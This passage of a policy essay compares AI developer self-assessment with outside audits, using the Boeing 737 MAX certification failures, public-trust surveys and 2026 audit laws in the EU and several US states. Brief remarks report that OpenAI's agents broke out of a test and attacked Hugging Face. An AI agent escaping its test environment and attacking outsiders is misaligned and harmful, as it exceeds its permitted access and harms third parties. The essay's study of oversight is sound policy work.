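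The FAA, meanwhile, was often an outsider with little access. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA also didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that the employees representing the FAA were independent enough.

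Being outside the company didn't always make the FAA impartial either. Its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affecting safety.

The strongest official defence of delegation is the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which calls it "an appropriate and effective tool" and warns against dismantling it. The committee points out that the FAA kept control of approving the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before delegating that approval. Boeing therefore didn't simply approve its own software, but years of direct government review also failed to correct the flaw, so the case can't be only a lesson about delegation.

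The committee also cites the fall in the US airline fatality rate, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Delegation existed throughout, so it is compatible with very safe flying. However, the figure covers only American airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft that the FAA had certified.

The two reports also had different purposes. Democratic staff wrote the House report after an investigation that used internal documents and whistleblowers, while the special committee described its approach as collaborative and said it was not looking for fault. They agree more than their tone suggests. The special committee and the department's watchdog both found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and the House staff took the crash of two compliant aircraft as proof that the process was flawed.

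Later events show where self-assessment can work. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for MAX aircraft, which confirm that each new plane is fit for delivery. Airways reports that Boeing regained this power for alternating weeks in September 2025. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, an eight-month review then found Boeing's results comparable with those of FAA inspections, and Boeing regained the power in full in July 2026.

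That comparison is useful evidence that a company can check its own products honestly, although Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. But checking that a plane matches an approved design is more routine than deciding whether a new design is safe, which is where MCAS went wrong. AI testing involves both. Running an established prompt injection test is fairly routine, but deciding whether an unfamiliar ability crosses a threshold takes judgement, which a commercial incentive can more easily influence.

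### Adoption and well-placed trust

The argument from adoption treats distrust as a cost:

- Useful AI does good only if people use it.
- Distrust stops some people from using it.
- Therefore governments should raise trust.

The Tony Blair Institute makes a careful version of this case, arguing that low trust can slow the rollout of systems that work well and benefit society. It bases this on a survey of 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025, in which 38% cited a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it, more than cited any other barrier.

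The survey gives only limited support to the idea that distrust of company testing keeps people from using AI. Distrusting "AI content" most naturally means doubting whether an answer is correct, which a person can do without any view on how the developer tested for cyberattacks. Weekly users were less likely than people who had never used AI to see it as a risk to society (26% compared with 56%). But, as with the frequent users in the American surveys, this doesn't show that using AI creates trust, and the institute calls the relationship a self-reinforcing spiral.

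In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and withhold trust from those who aren't. She rejects the goal of simply raising trust. By her standard, a fall in trust is an improvement if a company has been hiding its failures.

The institute is closer to O'Neill's view than the subtitle *Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption* suggests. It wants "justified trust", says that marketing alone can't achieve this, and acknowledges that misplaced trust can cause harm. They still differ in how they would measure success. If a government measures it by adoption, getting more people to use AI is enough, but O'Neill would also need to know whether the systems deserved those people's confidence.

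The difference matters most when better checks cost much more than reassurance. In *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025), Jakob Mökander of the institute says that people want "reassurance that the technology is safe to use". He and his colleagues call for robust safety testing and a national outreach programme, which could include open days at AI laboratories. A laboratory tour may reassure visitors, but they would learn very little about whether the tests are any good.

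Reassurance can also last a long time without good checks, because serious failures are rare. An aircraft or AI model with a hidden flaw behaves normally almost all the time, so each uneventful day seems to confirm that the certifier was right. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. In August 2018, less than three months before that crash, the FAA was still publicising a 95% fall in the US fatality rate over 20 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Passengers had good reasons to trust American aviation in general, but they could not have known that this aircraft was an exception.

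O'Neill suggests that better evidence would be whether the party asking for trust makes itself vulnerable. A shop that lets customers return anything they don't like gives them a reason to trust its goods. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm, or let an outsider publish findings that the company can't edit. These steps might raise trust no more than a good advertising campaign would, but they would harm an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one.

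The adoption argument therefore doesn't consistently count for or against self-assessment. It supports outside review if people find that more reassuring, but it also supports a weak certificate with a familiar logo if that reassures them just as well.

### Dividing the work when people distrust governments too

Leaving assessment entirely to a regulator wouldn't satisfy the public either. In the 2023 polls that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed, 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Britain and the United States, nearly two-thirds thought regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough.

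If people doubt companies' motives and governments' competence, dividing the work makes sense. The company runs the tests, because it has the model and the expertise. An outside expert with no stake in the release examines the tests and repeats the most important ones. The regulator decides whether the result is good enough, because it has legal authority and answers to voters. The FAA defends a similar division on practical grounds, saying that letting Boeing issue some certificates frees government inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

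Several checks help only if they don't all depend on the same information. If three assessors each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1% of those models will get past all three. But if the outsider and the regulator see only what the company shows them, and the company leaves out the decisive result 10% of the time, adding reviewers can't bring the failure rate below 10%. The FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS, so its review repeated Boeing's omissions.

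The main objection to dividing the work is that each party can blame the others. The developer can say the regulator approved its model, the regulator can say it relied on expert advice, and the expert can say the developer withheld data. The Boeing 737 MAX case supports this objection. Boeing's representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew, and the FAA approved what it understood of the design. After the crashes, which killed 346 people, several of those involved could truthfully say they had followed the rules.

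However, several parties can share the work while one party remains responsible for each decision. In American aviation, the manufacturer must show that an aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. This makes clear who answers for compliance, but on the MAX nobody had to pass on a safety concern that the rules didn't cover. The House staff saw the simulator result as a strong argument for a duty to disclose. The law could require an AI developer to hand over any result that bears on the release decision, and keep the developer liable even after approval. The outside expert would answer for the accuracy of its report, and the regulator for the decision to allow release. They might still argue after a disaster, but a court would have a clear record of what each of them knew.

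A single assessor would be easier to hold responsible, but that matters little if the assessor is the developer, which can withhold evidence of its own mistakes. A regulator working alone would also be easier to hold responsible, but it would be hard to rely on because it would lack much of the knowledge it needed.

### Self-assessment as a step and as the final word

None of these arguments is a good reason to stop developers testing their own models. The reliability argument comes closest, because if a company hides bad results, its good ones are almost worthless as evidence. But Boeing's internal tests and warnings were the best evidence anyone had, and fewer tests would have left even less to find. The sensible response to concealment is to make the company disclose its results and have someone else check them.

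Concerns about reliability count heavily against giving a developer the final word, at least for serious risks that require judgement, and would even if the public were content. Concerns about legitimacy support the same conclusion when the risk falls on people who never chose the product. The legitimacy argument is much weaker for a product like a music recommender, because its users bear most of the consequences and can easily stop using it.

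The legitimacy argument is also the only one of the three in which distrust itself, rather than the reason behind it, counts against self-assessment. It could also apply to tests before release, which none of the surveys asked about. OpenAI exposed outsiders to risk while assessing its own models when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. People who accept that a developer should run its own tests may still want someone else to decide whether those tests are safe.

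## Rules and schemes compared with what the public asks for

Before 2028, no American law will require a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit. Illinois passed the first law to require one in July 2026, and the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. As of December 2026, outside assessors in the United States worked inside frontier developers only by invitation.

In surveys and focus groups, people asked for an expert assessor with nothing to gain from the result, and for someone outside the company who could act on it. Current schemes vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

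| Scheme and status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the public sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties start in December 2027 and August 2028) | Mostly the provider alone | Usually no outside assessor | A CE mark and, for most systems, a database entry | National authorities can order a system off the market |
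| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | The provider, usually with external evaluators | The provider | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed, audits from 2028) | The developer, while an auditor checks compliance every year | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | Nobody outside the developer, though violations bring civil penalties |
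| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed, in operation by 2028 and 2029) | The developer, plus a state-designated verifier if it wants one | The developer | Criteria for verifiers and a register of auditors, but not their findings | Nobody outside the developer |
| Connecticut pilot (October 2027 to March 2031) | The developer, plus one of up to five verifiers if it takes part | The developer chooses, and the law has no rule on payment | The developer's participation, in a form the verifier sets | Nobody outside the developer |
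| White House accord (signed September 2026, voluntary) | The developer, with an external auditor | Presumably the developer | Whatever the company decides to publish | Nobody outside the developer |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on embedded evaluators (voluntary) | The developer, with outsiders working inside it | Presumably the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Nobody outside the developer |

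### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. For most of these systems, the provider (usually the developer) carries out the conformity assessment alone. The provider checks its own quality controls and technical documents, declares that the system complies, and applies the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition, which must be assessed by a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national authority) unless the provider has followed recognised technical standards.

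These duties haven't started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

This is self-assessment backed by legal penalties. Authorities can order a faulty system off the market, so enforcement is fairly strong, but there is usually no independent assessor. It is also the clearest case of a scheme that could wrongly appear independent. A job applicant who sees a CE mark on a hiring tool could easily think an official body had examined it, since British focus group participants understood "certified" in much that way.

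General-purpose models come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it that summer.

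Companies that follow the code bring in independent external evaluators as well as running their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company itself judges whether the two models are similarly safe, so its own assessment partly determines whether an outsider tests the new one. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

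Unlike the American schemes, the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this if a company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can then order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

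An assessor that the developer didn't choose, working for an authority that can remove the model, comes closest to what the public asks for. But the Commission holds this power in reserve, and most models will probably never undergo such an assessment. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will do so.

### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

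The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Some duties, including whistleblower protections, begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that these companies must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the act and whether their internal controls work. Auditors must be free of certain conflicts of interest and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), have technical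 expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act is therefore one of the few schemes that legally require both things the public wants from assessors, independence and expertise.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also give the report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, apparently without the redactions. Both could then check whether the full report supports its published conclusions. That would be an improvement on METR's review of Anthropic, where redactions left readers to rely on METR's judgement.

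The audit's main weakness is that a company could pass by keeping to lenient thresholds. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer did what the act and the framework require. In the dispute over whether Anthropic's models had doubled the pace of its research, an auditor could have reported that Anthropic misapplied its threshold, but the act doesn't clearly give an auditor the job of deciding whether doubling was the right threshold.

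A yearly audit is also slow by the industry's standards. At OpenAI's recent pace, four or five models would come out between audits. The developer therefore still tests each new model and decides whether to release it, and the auditor examines those decisions afterwards.

Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice. Cooley lists this as a risk for its clients, but exposing such problems is a large part of what the public wants from audits. Cooley also suggests that companies review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to audits. If companies use privilege widely, auditors and the state may see less than the act seems to provide for.

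### California: rules for auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early version would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its AI (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By June 2026, the bill no longer included that presumption but would have created a state commission to write safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

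The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps only a procedure for recognising independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Under the law, no developer has to hire one. Verifiers can charge developers market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

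The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audited work at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law dropped that ban, so they can seek one as soon as the audit ends.

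The most useful provision may be the one that requires an auditor to list anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Such a list would make it much harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

California will be able to remove auditors from the register, but these two laws give it little new power over developers. A developer that never hires an auditor can keep assessing itself as it does now.

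The names make the system sound stronger than it is. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as "a first-in-the-nation framework for independent, third-party assessments" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A news article reproduced on the senator's website more accurately describes the two laws as the infrastructure for a voluntary system. Auditors will also have to show their registration numbers in advertisements. A number mainly shows that an auditor has registered and supplied information about itself, but customers may well take it as state approval. The agency must publish a disclaimer on its website, where few people who see the advertisement are likely to look.

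### Connecticut: a choice of up to five verifiers

Connecticut's pilot starts on 1 October 2027, and no company has to take part. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations. The pilot replaces a very similar one in an earlier bill, according to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

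Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to measure it. Verifiers can therefore specialise, perhaps in children's safety or in privacy, and the state may learn which methods work. But if two verifiers set different limits for the same harm, a developer can choose the more lenient one. The department can prevent this only by rejecting weak proposals, which requires expertise that a consumer protection department may not have.

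Developers get only a limited reward for having a model verified. If somebody sues over an injury or property damage, the company can show the court that its model was verified, but only for the harms that the verification covered. It can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

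The commissioner can also revoke a verifier's approval if a model it passed causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers a stronger incentive to guard against common harms, such as leaks of personal data, than against rare disasters, because a verifier could pass dangerous models for years before one caused a catastrophe.

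The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to count the companies taking part, but probably not to find out whether verified models cause less harm.

### The White House accord and the pledges on evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

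"External auditor" may be the easiest term in these schemes to misunderstand. In business it normally means a firm that the company hires, but members of the public could reasonably take it to mean an inspector who answers to the government. A company could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one and arguably still be keeping its promise to have an external auditor.

The pledges on embedded evaluators would give evaluators more access. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who tests only finished models couldn't have noticed the behaviour in OpenAI's research environment that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, but an evaluator working inside the company in May or June might have.

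Working inside a company also makes an evaluator dependent on it. The company controls the building, the data and the contract, and people who share an office for months may become reluctant to embarrass one another. The terms of the arrangement therefore matter more than whether it is called "embedded". Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact METR's report.

Anthropic proposed better terms for a future law in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Evaluators would receive a developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. They would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer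 treated them. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, but it is unclear from the quoted terms whether their fee would count as one.

### What different levels of audit can establish

An outside audit can range from a week with a finished model to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell these audits apart.

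| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | How a particular system behaves | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A wider picture of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
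| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with deeper access | Conclusions about the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect attempts to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet possible |

Higher levels and broader audits require more access. This can include access to a model's internal workings, its training, how the company divides up its computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise material that the company can't share directly, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

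Brundage and colleagues want audits to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The summer's incidents support this. An AAL-1 audit of a finished OpenAI model could have been accurate and still missed what its agents were doing in the research environment.

They also want a finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major update to the model. That would fix a common problem with certificates, which usually stay on display until they expire, even if their assumptions have already failed. Illinois requires only an annual audit. Connecticut's verifiers must at least have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change.

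Even a good audit cannot currently rule out serious deception by the company, because only an AAL-4 audit would do so and nobody can yet perform one. The numbering could also mislead people, who may think a model with "Level 1 assurance" has the top grade when it has the lowest.

The co-authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if such audits became common, so the proposal's claims about demand deserve careful scrutiny. This interest matters less for the levels themselves, because someone designing a scheme only to sell audits would be unlikely to say that the two best versions aren't available.

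### Why it matters who chooses and pays

Payment can affect an audit even without fraud. As an invented example, suppose an assessor makes $1 million in profit from each annual audit and has a 90% chance of being rehired every year. It can expect nine more audits on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If a critical report cuts that yearly chance to 50%, it can expect only one more (0.5 ÷ 0.5) and loses $8 million in expected profit. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is therefore not enough, because an auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds still has a better chance of being rehired if it is lenient.

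The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and they used to choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. The trial moved 233 of 473 factories to a reformed system and kept the rest in the old one.

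The reform changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements found that 59% did, so auditors had passed at least 52 of every 59 factories over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, a pattern that carelessness would be unlikely to produce.

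Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories outside the system. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement in reporting didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

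The trial is strong evidence that incentives can corrupt third-party assessment, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much as who paid. Measurements are also easier to repeat for smoke than for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold defined in words. This makes bias harder to prove in AI assessments, which may make it more tempting for assessors.

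Having clients pay their own auditors has also caused trouble in wealthy countries with large professional firms. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period.

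The fund would copy two important parts of the Gujarat reform, since no developer could choose its assessor or threaten to stop paying it. But the companies would still provide most of the money. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could all give less after a year of harsh reports, so the fund would probably need a law requiring them to contribute. Another body would also need to repeat some of the tests. A government institute could rerun a random sample of each assessor's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

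Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was voluntary, and the sites that carried it paid for it. The comparison used data from automated tests that looked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, seemed to identify slightly better sites.

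The likely reason is that a seal is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. If the certifier checks very little, even an honest certifier will give seals to dubious sites as easily as to honest ones, and the dubious sites have more reason to want them.

This is a warning for the voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut, though it applies more to small sellers of AI products than to the frontier developers. OpenAI and Google are already well known and don't need an unfamiliar seal to attract customers, but a little-known company selling a chatbot for children might need one badly. The difference between TRUSTe and BBBOnline also suggests that voluntary certification can be useful if its requirements are strict enough to keep bad products out.

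### Fathom's case and the insurance alternative

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, thinks private verifiers can do what governments can't. At a panel in February 2026, Shana Mansbach, a vice president at Fathom, argued that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that few people outside the frontier developers have the technical knowledge to write them (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). So the government, she said, should choose the outcomes it wants, such as child safety and data privacy, and authorise competing organisations to test for them.

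She expected companies to volunteer because they would gain clearer legal liability, access to insurance, and an advantage with customers. She compared verification to the safety mark from UL, the American product-testing company, though she acknowledged that the comparison is only partial. Competition between verifiers would also lead them to keep improving their tests, which is necessary because existing tests soon become outdated. OpenAI, for example, had to retire some of its own.

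The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts that private verifiers may be closer to the technology than any agency, but objects to letting developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to assess them properly.

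The essay describes SB 813 as a failed bill, but California has since enacted it, without the protection from lawsuits the essay mentions. The objection still applies, because the law lets a developer choose and pay its verifier. It also applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. That bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

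The two sides disagree mainly about what verifiers would compete on. Competition raises standards if the customers who ask for a certificate suffer when it proves worthless. A school district that buys a chatbot cares whether it harms pupils, so it has reason to prefer a strict verifier, but it has little reason to find out whether the underlying model could help someone attack a hospital in another country. Fathom's argument is therefore fairly convincing for harms to a product's own users, but when the harm falls on strangers, no customer demands a strict verifier and the developer can choose a lenient one without losing business.

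Insurance would help with both kinds of harm, since a court can make a developer pay a stranger too. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy's limit, and a developer no more than its assets, so neither has a financial reason to count the full cost of the largest disasters. Insurers also need past cases to set a price, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Mansbach said that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI, so requiring insurance could temporarily amount to a ban or lead to policies with many exclusions.

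The Institute for Law & AI probably has the better diagnosis, given what happened in Gujarat, but insurance isn't the only remedy. A state could keep Fathom's competing verifiers but assign them to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy to stay on the state's list, instead of competing for developers' business. None of the state laws does this, but Connecticut's leaves payment open, and the department could test the idea if it found the money.

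### A verdict with no power behind it

Even an expert, independent assessor can have no effect on a release. Most Americans in the Verasight poll wanted the federal government to be able to block a system found to pose a risk. Of the schemes compared here, only the European rules give a public authority that power. Illinois can penalise a company for breaking the act, but a company could follow every required procedure and still release a dangerous model.

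Some of the pressure for a stronger rule comes from a developer, Anthropic. In a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted a qualified third party to test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Such rules might burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic, and many Americans suspect AI companies of seeking that advantage when they propose regulation. But the rules would also bind Anthropic and take the final decision on releasing its models away from it.

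Even under Amodei's plan, developers would still do much of the assessment work. They would test models during training, when outsiders are rarely present, and would presumably supply much of the material the third party examined. They would lose only the right to overrule an unfavourable verdict. OpenAI had that right when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and no American scheme then in force would have stopped it from releasing the model.
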